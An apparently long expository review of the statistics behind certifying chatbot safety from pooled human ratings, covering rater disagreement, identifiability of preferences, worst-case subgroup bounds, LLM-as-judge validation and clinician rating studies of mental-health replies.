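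A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons then ranks the options by average utility. Deviations that follow a bell curve or a uniform distribution satisfy the second condition.

The proof relies on the fit ranking options by Borda count. Suppose *a* has a higher average utility than *b*. Against any third option, *a* and *b* have deviations of the same shape, but *a* has a higher average, so it wins at least as often as *b*. In direct comparisons between *a* and *b*, each would win half the time if their averages were equal, so *a*'s higher average means it wins more than half. Adding up these win rates gives *a* the higher Borda count.

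The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A severe rater violates independence, because a downward deviation on one answer predicts a downward deviation on the next. But severity cancels out when the same person compares two answers, so the conclusion still holds if the remaining deviations meet the conditions.

Independence is still a strong requirement, and deviations with the same distribution aren't enough. Suppose three equally large groups value answer A at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and answer B, in the same order, at 0, 1 and −1. The deviations from each answer's average are −1, 0 and 1, so the two distributions are identical. A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0, but two of the three groups prefer B.

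Stable tastes tend to produce this kind of dependence, because someone who dislikes one blunt answer will probably dislike the next. The theorem therefore fits disagreement that behaves like independent noise for each option, and is much less reassuring when disagreement persists across options.

### Why safety judgements are likely to break the conditions

Safety judgements rarely have the same spread for every output. Nearly everyone may be content with an answer that expresses sympathy and gives a crisis number, so judgements of it vary little. An answer that discusses medication doses may help most readers a little but endanger a few, so judgements of it have a wide, lopsided spread. The deviations for these two answers can't share a distribution.

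Siththaranjan and colleagues used artificial data to test the effect of an unequal spread. They gave each option a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility for an option equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value the option at twice its number and the other half at zero. The average utility still equals the number, so option 1 has the highest average. But by the definition of the Borda count, option 1 scores 0.55, while option 0.79, on which all raters agree, scores 0.89. The model they fitted to the comparisons closely followed the Borda count.

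That error happens to favour the cautious choice. But in safety work the harm often falls on a minority, and the same error can then favour the dangerous answer, as it did with the reply that offended one rater in ten.

Refusals are another likely source of disagreement that affects some systems more than others. In the ratings that Ford and colleagues collected, refusals belong to the lowest category of harm, and the Claude models refused most often, so the researchers warn that harm scores have to be read alongside refusal rates. If a chatbot serves distressed users, some raters may consider a refusal safe while others consider it abandonment. That disagreement would mainly affect the ratings of the system that refuses most. The study's statistical model gives each annotator a single severity across all eight AI models, so it cannot represent an annotator who is harsh only on refusals.

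The instructions can have the same effect. Helpfulness and harmlessness, the two objectives behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, often favour the same answer to a question about cooking. They conflict when someone asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Mixing ratings made for the two objectives therefore produces little disagreement on ordinary requests and a lot on dangerous ones, which matter most to a safety certificate.

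### What four common claims need

The table shows which of the six assumptions each of the four claims requires. "A is preferred to B" means that more than half of the target population prefer A, except where a cell gives a different definition. "Object" means to find the behaviour unacceptable.

| Does the claim need this assumption? | A is preferred to B | The average rating exceeds a threshold | At most a share *p* of people object | No sizeable group objects |
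|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters read the criterion alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They use the scale alike | No, if each rater judges both systems | Yes, if the threshold stands for a level of quality | No, if each rater gives their own yes or no | Yes, unless the data record the groups |
| Their differences do not depend on the output | No for a majority; yes for a higher average utility | No | No, if the data show who objected | Yes, unless the data record the groups |
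| Their errors are independent | Yes, except for errors that affect both systems equally | Yes | Yes, and errors must also be rare | Yes, and errors must also be rare |
| The panel stands for the target population | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within each group |
| Their standards are stable | Less so, if raters see both systems in random order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A claim about the average rating doesn't require any particular pattern of agreement among raters, so it implies little about the people who disagree. Suppose 85% of raters give a chatbot 4.6 on average and the other 15% give it 1.5. The mean is 0.85 × 4.6 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 4.14, which passes a threshold of 4 even though the minority finds the chatbot close to harmful. If that minority made up 25% of the target population, the population mean would be 3.83 and the chatbot would fail, so the verdict depends on whom the developer recruited.

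The auditor's own mean of 4.26 would allow up to 18.5% of the ratings to be 1s, provided that all the others were 5s.

To certify a limit on the share of people who object, the auditor has to count people, but a pooled file contains only ratings, with no rater identities. Suppose raters judged an answer unacceptable in 150 of the 5,000 ratings, or 3%. Since each of the 250 raters scored 20 answers, these objections could come from eight people who disliked almost everything, or from 150 people who each disliked one answer. In the first case about 3% of raters ever objected, and in the second 60% did. The auditor can't tell which is closer to the truth. Anonymous forced choices between two outputs are even less informative. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that they reveal the direction of the overall preference but not how much persistent disagreement lies behind it.

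Slips are also a bigger problem for small shares than for averages. If 1% of people object to an answer and 2% of all raters tick the wrong box by accident, about 3% of the ratings will be objections. Adding raters would only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise. The errors don't cancel out, even though they are independent, because almost all raters have no objection and can only slip by recording one.

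### The rate inside a hidden group

A low overall rate is weak evidence that no sizeable group objects. In a population of 1,000 people, an objection rate of 3% means 30 objectors. All 30 could belong to the same group of 100, where the rate would be 30%. If a group has 30 members or fewer, every one of them could object. In general, when a share *p* of the population objects, the rate inside a hidden group that makes up a share *g* of the population can be as high as

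min(1, *p*/*g*)

This is a simple case of a more general result. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study how badly a prediction model can perform on any group of at least a given size. The worst group consists of the cases with the highest expected losses, so the worst-case loss is the average over those cases. When the loss is 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise, and any set of people can form a group, this average is min(1, *p*/*g*).

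Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find what they call a certificate of robustness, the smallest group size at which the worst-case rate stays within a limit the auditor sets. If 3% of people object overall and the limit is 10%, that size is 30% of the population. The overall figure alone therefore guarantees the limit only for groups at least that large. To guarantee it for every group that makes up a tenth of the population, the overall rate would have to be 1% or lower.

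The bound is deliberately pessimistic because the worst group may be just the objectors plus some other people, with no recognisable trait in common. If the auditor records raters' ages and finds objection rates between 2% and 5% in every age band, no group defined by age alone can exceed 5%, apart from sampling error.

But checking traits one at a time can miss a problem that appears when they are combined. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone. For any group that depends on an unrecorded trait, such as having survived a suicide attempt, the auditor again has only the bound min(1, *p*/*g*).

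### Every standard has to combine judgements

A defender of pooled scores can reply that disagreement among raters doesn't make a certificate defective, because every standard has to combine conflicting judgements. A speed limit, for example, is one number for drivers who would choose different speeds. Some raters will object to almost anything a chatbot could say to a suicidal user, and if each of them had a veto, no system would pass. On this view, it is enough that the pooled score included the ratings of the 15% who gave the chatbot 1.5, even though the other raters outweighed them.

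Someone does have to combine the ratings, as the objection says, and a majority may be a reasonable way to do it. But the ratings themselves don't determine how to combine them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in social choice, the study of collective decisions, that treats the rule for combining them as a normative design choice rather than a neutral step. It also cites findings that the make-up of the panel and the rating scale can change how a trained model behaves.

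If everyone in the minority gave the chatbot with a mean of 4.14 a 1 or a 2, it would pass a rule that the mean must exceed 4 and a rule that most raters must score it above 2. It would fail a rule that at most 10% of raters may score it 2 or lower. The auditor can defend any of these rules, but readers can't tell which one the chatbot passed from a certificate worded only as "acceptable to human raters".

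A rule about hidden groups also involves choices about how large a group counts as sizeable and what rate is tolerable within it. Li and colleagues connect their worst-case measure to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Someone who cares about total welfare could reject that principle and still accept that the certificate should state which principle it applies.

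The objection also covers only part of the problem. People whose values differ from the majority's can fairly be said to have lost a vote, but that doesn't describe raters who scored the user's message by mistake, copied the same faulty hint or came from the wrong population. Those are faults in the evidence, and no choice of rule makes them legitimate.

### Raters who share the same mistake

Even perfectly homogeneous raters can produce a false certificate. A summary is normally considered faithful only if the document supports every sentence in it. But most collections of rated summaries contain a single human verdict on each whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people pass a summary when most of it is right.

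Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence separately in four such collections, then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, which matches the strict rule, while the mean gives partial credit. For a summary with three sentences and one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people follow the strict rule and the models rarely misjudge a sentence, human verdicts should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which sentences are right or wrong independently, and they checked 100 summaries by hand to confirm that the models were accurate enough.

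In two collections, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean for all five models, by up to 0.12. In the other two, this held for three of the five models. The researchers then reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed. They found that between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection. The samples were small, with 10 to 28 sentences per collection, and the researchers reviewed them themselves.

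The correlations are good evidence against the strict rule but weaker evidence that people average. A rater who stops checking after a few accurate sentences would produce a similar pattern. Also, some of the errors were scraps of website text left in the summaries, which a reader might reasonably ignore. Whether raters average or stop early hardly matters for a certificate, because a summary with a false sentence passes either way.

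Suppose all 250 of the auditor's raters have this habit. The chatbot sends a user nine kind and sensible sentences and one that tells them to stop taking their medication. Every rater gives the answer a 4, so there is no hidden minority to protect, but the answer could still kill someone.

As with the missing crisis line, the auditor cannot detect the mistake from agreement statistics and has to change the question, for instance by asking raters to mark any sentence that could cause harm and failing every answer with a marked sentence. Rating smaller units only partly fixes the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared human verdicts on single sentences with model verdicts on the separate claims inside them, and the human verdicts again followed the mean more closely than the minimum.

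## What pooled ratings can and cannot reveal about disagreement

An auditor might hope to learn from the ratings themselves whether raters are homogeneous enough for a given claim. Suppose the chatbot's developer replaces its scores with pairwise comparisons that allow no ties, and the file records each choice but not who made it. The auditor can have as many comparisons as they like. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value.

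### One observed share, three unknowns

*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, works out what anonymous forced choices identify. In its model, each rater has a stable outlook, which includes their values and their reading of the instructions. For a given pair, a rater may prefer the first answer (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no preference to report (0), because the answers seem tied or impossible to compare, or because the rater would rather not say. The same rater can respond differently on different occasions, so let *m* be a rater's average response over many occasions. Three quantities then describe how the population sees the pair:

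- The average direction *μ* is the mean of *m* over all raters.
- Persistent disagreement *τ* is the variance of *m* across raters. It is 0 if every rater has the same *m*, and 1 if half of them always prefer the first answer and half always prefer the second.
- The share of non-answers *α* is the chance that a random rater has no preference to report.

A forced choice turns every non-answer into a pick, and the model assumes that raters do this by tossing a fair coin. The share who pick the first answer is then (1 + *μ*)/2. Unlimited data give the auditor this share, and therefore *μ*, but neither of the other two quantities. Three very different populations produce a 50–50 split:

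| Population | *τ* | *α* | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | Raters who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly between the answers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed, opposite views | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices show only the fourth column, which is the same in every row. Mixtures of these populations also fit. For any *μ*, the possible values are

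*α* ≤ 1 − |*μ*| and *τ* ≤ 1 − *α* − *μ*²

This is because a rater who has no preference on a share *a* of occasions has an average response *m* no further than 1 − *a* from zero. Since *m* lies between −1 and 1, *m*² is no larger than |*m*|, so it is also at most 1 − *a*. Averaged over all raters, *m*² is *τ* + *μ*² and *a* is *α*, so *τ* + *μ*² can't exceed 1 − *α*. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every combination within these limits describes some possible population, so pooled ratings leave both persistent disagreement and the share of non-answers ambiguous unless the vote is unanimous. With a 70–30 split (*μ* = 0.4), for example, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and non-answers could make up as much as 60% of responses.

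A better statistical test can't remove this ambiguity, because the populations produce the same data file. Any test for telling two of them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two. Yet each row of the table calls for a different response from the auditor. If raters waver, collecting more ratings averages out the wavering. If they fall into opposed camps, the auditor needs to report each camp separately, and if they have no preference, the auditor may need to ask a better question. An auditor who treats a split vote as noise is making an assumption that can't be tested with these data.

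The assumption that raters with no preference choose as if flipping a fair coin is also generous. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and always pick the longer answer, while the other 60% are evenly divided. The longer answer gets 70% of the votes, which wrongly suggests that raters prefer it overall. Showing the answers in random order would cancel a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

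### Asking the same rater twice

The table suggests one remedy, which is to have some raters judge the same pair again. A rater with average response *m* picks the first answer with probability (1 + *m*)/2. If the two choices are independent apart from the rater's stable outlook, they differ with probability

2 × (1 + *m*)/2 × (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 − *m*²)/2

Averaged over all raters, this is (1 − *μ*² − *τ*)/2. Two different raters, picked at random, disagree with probability (1 − *μ*²)/2. The difference is

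disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = *τ*/2

Suppose two raters disagree 40% of the time, and one rater disagrees with themselves 10% of the time. Then *τ* = 2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.6. The total variance of the choices, coded as +1 and −1, is 1 − *μ*² = 2 × 0.40 = 0.8, so three quarters of the variation would recur if the same people judged again. If raters had also disagreed with themselves 40% of the time, *τ* would be 0.

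The same method works for the auditor's original scores from 1 to 5. The variance of raters' stable views of an answer equals half the average squared gap between different raters' scores for that answer, minus half the average squared gap between one rater's two scores for it. This variance includes any difference in the raters' severity.

Even when single ratings are plentiful, estimating *τ* for one pair with a margin of error of ±0.1 can require almost 400 repeated judgements of that pair. But the formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so the auditor could instead collect one repeat for each of 400 pairs. That would show how much disagreement persists on average, but not which pairs it affects.

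The main practical problem is that raters may remember their first choice and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose different raters disagree 40% of the time and raters with no memory of their first choice would disagree with themselves 25% of the time, so that *τ* is 0.3. If raters copy a remembered choice in half of the repeats, self-disagreement falls to 12.5% and the formula gives 0.55. A longer gap between the two sessions reduces this error but gives raters' standards more time to drift, which makes the estimate of *τ* too low.

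Disagreement can also persist without being legitimate. A rater who misreads the instructions in the same way both times adds as much to *τ* as one with different values. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this. To distinguish misreadings from differences in values, an auditor would have to ask raters for their reasons.

### Letting raters abstain

Repeated ratings can't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, because someone forced to choose at random also appears to disagree with themselves. An abstain button separates the two groups by letting people with no preference say so. The share of raters who press it is *α*, and the share who pick the first answer minus the share who pick the second is *μ*. If 30% abstain and the rest split 35–35, then *α* = 0.3 and *μ* = 0, but *τ* could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. The auditor needs both abstentions and repeated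 ratings to identify all three quantities.

Saravanan and colleagues checked this with artificial data. They created three kinds of question, one with *τ* at 0.35, one with *α* at 0.35, and one with both at 0.02, and used the same values of *μ* for each. A rule based on anonymous choices sorted the questions little better than chance. With repeats added, the rule could pick out the questions with high persistent disagreement, and with abstentions added, it could pick out those with many non-answers, but it needed both to sort all three kinds reliably. Because the data came from the constructions in the proofs, the experiment confirms the algebra but is not evidence that real raters behave like the model.

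The model assumes, for instance, that adding the button doesn't change anyone's choice between the two answers, but some raters may press it to save effort. A single button also groups together people with different reasons for pressing it. A rater who finds both answers excellent and a rater who finds both dangerous may each press it, and a safety auditor needs to distinguish them. Separate buttons for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "can't judge" would be better.

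### Why average utility stays out of reach

Some certificates depend on how much people gain or lose, so the auditor may want the average utility of each answer rather than the average direction. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case with two kinds of rater who always pick the option they value more, and proved that anonymous comparisons don't even identify which of two options has the higher average utility. Procaccia and colleagues extended the result to raters who choose with Bradley-Terry randomness, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the chance of picking an option changes continuously with its utility.

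The earlier example with two answers to a distressed user shows why. In it, 20% of raters valued answer A, with its passage about free emergency care, at +10 and the other 80% valued it at −1, while everyone valued answer B at 0. With Bradley-Terry randomness, A wins about 41.5% of comparisons, although its average utility is 1.2. If everyone instead valued A at −0.34, it would again win about 41.5% of comparisons, but its average utility would be below B's. The two populations produce the same comparison data, even though ranking by average utility would put A first in one and B first in the other.

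Shirali and colleagues also show that, without information about raters, the usual estimators can't consistently recover even how much the utility gap varies from person to person. Their minimal remedy is to record which comparisons came from the same person, and two per person are enough. The two comparisons can be about different pairs. The analyst uses them to train a model that predicts how likely one person is to make any two given choices, then enters the same pair twice. The analyst can use the predictions to calculate the variance across raters of the chance of picking an answer, which equals *τ*/4. Nobody has to judge the same pair again, so raters' memory of earlier choices isn't a problem, but the estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates from different pairs to identical ones.

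The researchers use this variance to correct the Bradley-Terry fit, but the correction is an approximation for cases where raters' utilities don't differ too much. For the 80–20 population above, it implies that A should win about −16% of comparisons, which is impossible. The correction therefore fails when a small group has a lot at stake, which is when a safety auditor would most want it.

When one rater from every group judges each pair, there is an exact way to find which option has the higher average utility. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the groups are equally large, the odds in favour of A among unanimous verdicts depend only on the sum of the groups' utility gaps, which has the same sign as the average gap. However, this method discards every split verdict. For a panel of five with utility gaps of −1, −1, −1, −1 and +10, the sum is 6, so A wins over 99% of the unanimous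 verdicts, but only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three groups, a broad class of methods that train a chatbot directly on such verdicts cannot avoid this waste. They suggest fitting a separate utility model for each group and averaging the results. The auditor would need to know the groups in advance, but someone who has survived a suicide attempt may not want to tell a rating platform.

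### Rankings of three or more

Another option is to have each person rank several answers. Suppose half of the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, so everyone puts B in the middle. All three pairs split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 if half ranked B over A over C and the other half ranked C over A over B, which puts A in the middle for everyone. Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, but complete rankings can.

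Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved a general result of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025). According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, they show that comparing two responses at a time is not enough to identify the hidden variety of preferences in their model, but richer feedback such as rankings can. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that this requires rankings of at least three responses in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of ways to train chatbots on preferences.

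*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related methods that infer hidden types of rater while fitting a separate chatbot policy to each type. Shirali and colleagues object that such methods are complex, lack guarantees and need extra assumptions to make the types identifiable. Even if the types are identifiable, an auditor should interpret them carefully because they are patterns in the rankings. A type that dislikes direct questions about suicide could consist of survivors, people who misread the task, or both.

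Like the Borda count, though, rankings leave out how strongly each person feels.

### Response times

A person usually decides faster when one option is clearly better for them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover average utility from anonymous choices, even if each rater makes only one.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater's leaning starts at zero and wanders randomly over time, with a steady drift towards the answer they value more. The drift equals the difference between the rater's utilities for the two answers. The rater picks A when the leaning reaches a threshold *b*, and picks B when it reaches −*b*. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, but recording how long they take makes it possible to distinguish strong preferences from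 weak ones. In the 80–20 example, the model implies that raters who value A at +10 decide four to five times faster on average than those who value it at −1.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice for A as positive and each choice for B as negative, then weight each choice by a function of its response time. Very fast choices get a large weight and very slow ones almost none. They prove that, if the threshold is known, the weighted average equals the average utility gap in expectation, whatever the mix of raters. If the threshold is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, mostly the shortest ones.

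The method depends on the assumption that all raters share one threshold. A cautious person with strong views takes a long time to reach a high threshold, so the method would wrongly classify them as indifferent. It would classify someone who clicks without reading as passionate. Reading time also complicates the measurement, because a rater has to read two long answers before comparing them. The researchers discuss adjustments for differing thresholds and for time spent on anything other than deciding.

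In tests on artificial data and on a set of human choices between rewards at different times, the method performed about as well as a version that knew the true threshold. Estimates from choices alone remained biased regardless of the amount of data. Choosing between sums of money is much simpler than judging a reply to someone in crisis, where a rater may be slow because a lot is at stake. For use in a safety audit, the method still needs to be tested on ratings of that kind. Such a test would take little extra effort, because a rating platform can log response times without asking raters for anything more.

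### Many repeats per rater

If a rater compares the same two systems on the same task often enough, the auditor can estimate that rater's chance of preferring each, convert it into a utility gap and average the gaps across raters. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate the number of repeats needed, which depends on *Δ*, the smallest gap in average utility between any two systems.

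The obvious method restricts each estimate to the range of possible utility gaps. This cuts off errors on one side and leaves a bias, so the number of repeats has to grow with 1/*Δ*², quadrupling when *Δ* is halved. Better methods need a number that grows only with log(1/*Δ*), so halving *Δ* adds a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case, although one of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

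One of the better methods is simple enough to do by hand. If a rater picks A in *W* of *d* repeats, their estimated utility gap is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*W*) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − *W*))

where an empty sum counts as 0. Three picks out of four give 1.83 − 1 = 0.83. With a single comparison, the estimate is +1 or −1, and its average over raters is just *μ*, the average direction again.

The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on how sharply raters' choices respond to utility, so the number of comparisons needed can still be large. In the 80–20 example, A's true average is 1.2, but this estimate averages −0.17 with one comparison per rater and −0.29 with four, and becomes positive only at 31. A rater who picks A four times out of four might value it at 3 or at 10, and it takes many more comparisons to tell which.

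The theory assumes that a rater's repeated judgements are independent, but no rater will judge the same pair of answers 31 times without being influenced by memory. It also assumes that everyone's choices are equally random and that the analyst already knows how random they are. An auditor comparing whole systems could reduce the effect of memory by showing new answers to the same request each time, but differences in the answers' quality would add variation. Existing data also contain far too few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

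### Marking every defensible answer

All of these methods start from a choice between two outputs. Forced choice also distorts ratings of a single output, as in the earlier example where raters who could defend either verdict decided the majority. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they could defend. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set. They prove that when a task has no option for raters who could defend more than one answer, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

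This matters for audits that use an automated judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. Developers usually validate a judge by pooling several human ratings of each output into one "gold" label and checking how often the judge matches it. Suppose raters find both "harmful" and "not harmful" reasonable for a borderline reply, but most tick "not harmful" when in doubt. A judge that also treats both labels as reasonable but defaults to "harmful" counts as wrong, while a judge that never detects harm in such replies counts as right. Going by this score, the auditor would choose the judge that is worse at detecting possible harm.

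In the published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. According to an earlier version, which covered eight models, they measured performance by how often a judge would make the same decision as people about whether to block an output, and by how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity.

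The earlier version also shows that the judges handled doubt differently. On a task about the fluency of summaries, models that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on one standard measure of agreement, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result shows a risk in the selection method but doesn't indicate which current judge to use.

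The existing datasets of human ratings contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who ticked one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values taken from the models' behaviour and used the same value for every output in a task. Real raters may fall outside that range. The 31% is also the largest loss found, not a typical one. In the earlier version, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as response sets until the share of people assumed to accept the other label too reached about 20% to 30%.

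An auditor can measure the share among their own raters with modest effort. Guerdan and colleagues recommend including a clearly defined "maybe" option from the start or, if the developer has already collected forced choices, having people re-rate a small subset in both formats. In their simulations, 100 such paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with complete response sets.

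## How much raters differ when they judge AI behaviour

Abstain buttons and repeated ratings are worth adding only if raters of AI outputs differ enough to change a verdict. The evidence closest to the auditor's chatbot comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot replies about mental health. They agreed so little that the researchers call an average of their scores an arithmetic compromise, which may not match any psychiatrist's judgement.

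### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. The problems ranged from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered all 90 messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two factors concerned harm, and the other six covered qualities such as empathy, correctness and "boundaries", which is how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and when to see a professional.

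The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor, and good reliability starts at 0.60. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the correlations to between 0.223 and 0.556, still short of good. Krippendorff's alpha was lower, and for boundaries it was −0.203.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as structured disagreement, worse than chance. But alpha can be negative even when raters don't disagree about which replies are better. Suppose two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2. Alpha is then −0.5, because randomly shuffling the scores would sometimes put three 4s on one reply, which never happens in the actual scores. Something similar happened with the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies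 a 2 and averaged 2.13, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 3.82. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is tiny but positive, so on the whole the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together slightly.

A gap of 1.69 points averaged over 360 replies is too large and steady to be carelessness. In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists explained their criteria. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and didn't penalise a harmless reply for missing a chance to help more. Rater B worried about replies so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Rater C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A gave high marks for boundaries if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested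 professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and doubt that further calibration would help.

The wording of the rubric may explain part of the gap on boundaries. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a score of 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends a doctor fits neither description. Rater C insisted on the disclaimer, while Rater A overlooked its absence. A rule for such replies would probably have brought their scores closer. It would not have shown which of them is right about users, so Jafari and colleagues have a point that one psychiatrist's judgement would have had to be overruled. But readers of a certificate could at least have seen which rule the raters followed.

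### Suicide, self-harm and the size of the disagreement

The six replies that the psychiatrists disagreed about most all concerned suicide or self-harm. By topic, the average distance of their scores from the mean was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Replies about hallucinations had a slightly higher average than any of these, at 0.602, so the topic averages don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

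The psychiatrists thought most replies fairly safe, with average scores between 3.94 and 4.73 for severity of harm on a five-point scale. Because the replies differed so little, even modest differences between raters dominated the correlation. On average, the scores lay only about half a point from their mean, so a correlation of 0.186 for severity doesn't mean that the psychiatrists saw completely different dangers. But if a certificate has a pass mark of 4, half a point can decide whether a system passes.

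Rater C gave the highest average harm scores, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that C saw the most potential harm, but in their printed rubric 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed that rubric, C was the strictest of the three on boundaries and the most lenient on harm. A single measure of strictness could not then describe C, and an adjustment that raised all of C's scores would correct the boundary scores but distort the harm scores.

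Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels. Three raters are enough to refute the assumption that trained experts with a shared rubric will agree. But a panel of three can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, or separate an outlook from the habits of the one person who holds it. Without Rater C, the gap on boundaries shrinks from 1.69 points to 0.28. The study's narrow confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because resampling three people's scores can't show what a fourth would have said. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation was noise.

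### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

A second study of clinicians reached a very different result. VERA-MH, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user and another judges the chatbot. To get a human standard for checking the judge, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation.

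The rubric covers five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. The clinicians rated each dimension as "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" or "Not Relevant". A 30-item form listed the behaviours that belong in each category, and the worst behaviour present determined the rating. Alpha across the five dimensions was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82).

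| | Three psychiatrists | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Each rated everything | Two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists, three per conversation |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 | Find listed behaviours, which determine one of four categories |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each batch of 30 conversations |
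| Alpha, all factors or dimensions pooled | 0.147 | 0.77 |
| Researchers' employers | Mostly Stanford University | Spring Health, which also employed the raters |

The choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference, because both studies report Krippendorff's alpha for their pooled data, and Bentley and colleagues got similar values when they took the order of the categories into account. What the raters were judging explains some of it. The VERA-MH ratings were spread fairly evenly, with 31% Best Practice, 34% Suboptimal and 24% High Potential for Harm, so the clinicians could agree on large differences between conversations. The psychiatrists mostly compared replies that they all considered fairly safe.

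The raters' background probably matters too, since all six clinicians worked for Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and shared rules on managing risk may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. The feedback between batches may have prevented drift, but it also makes the result harder to extend to clinicians who don't receive it. All ten authors work for and hold equity in the company that developed the test, so they have a financial interest in a high alpha. They have published the conversations, ratings and code, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, but only a new panel from outside Spring Health could test whether other clinicians agree as closely.

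Neither result is unusual for psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues report that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians who saw the patient in person ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

### Whether a narrow rubric removes disagreement or hides it

Some disagreement disappears when the question is narrower. Two clinicians who read the same transcript can check whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. If they instead score "safety" from 1 to 5, one may base the score on whether the chatbot asked and the other on its tone, so their scores can differ even if they agree on every detail of the conversation.

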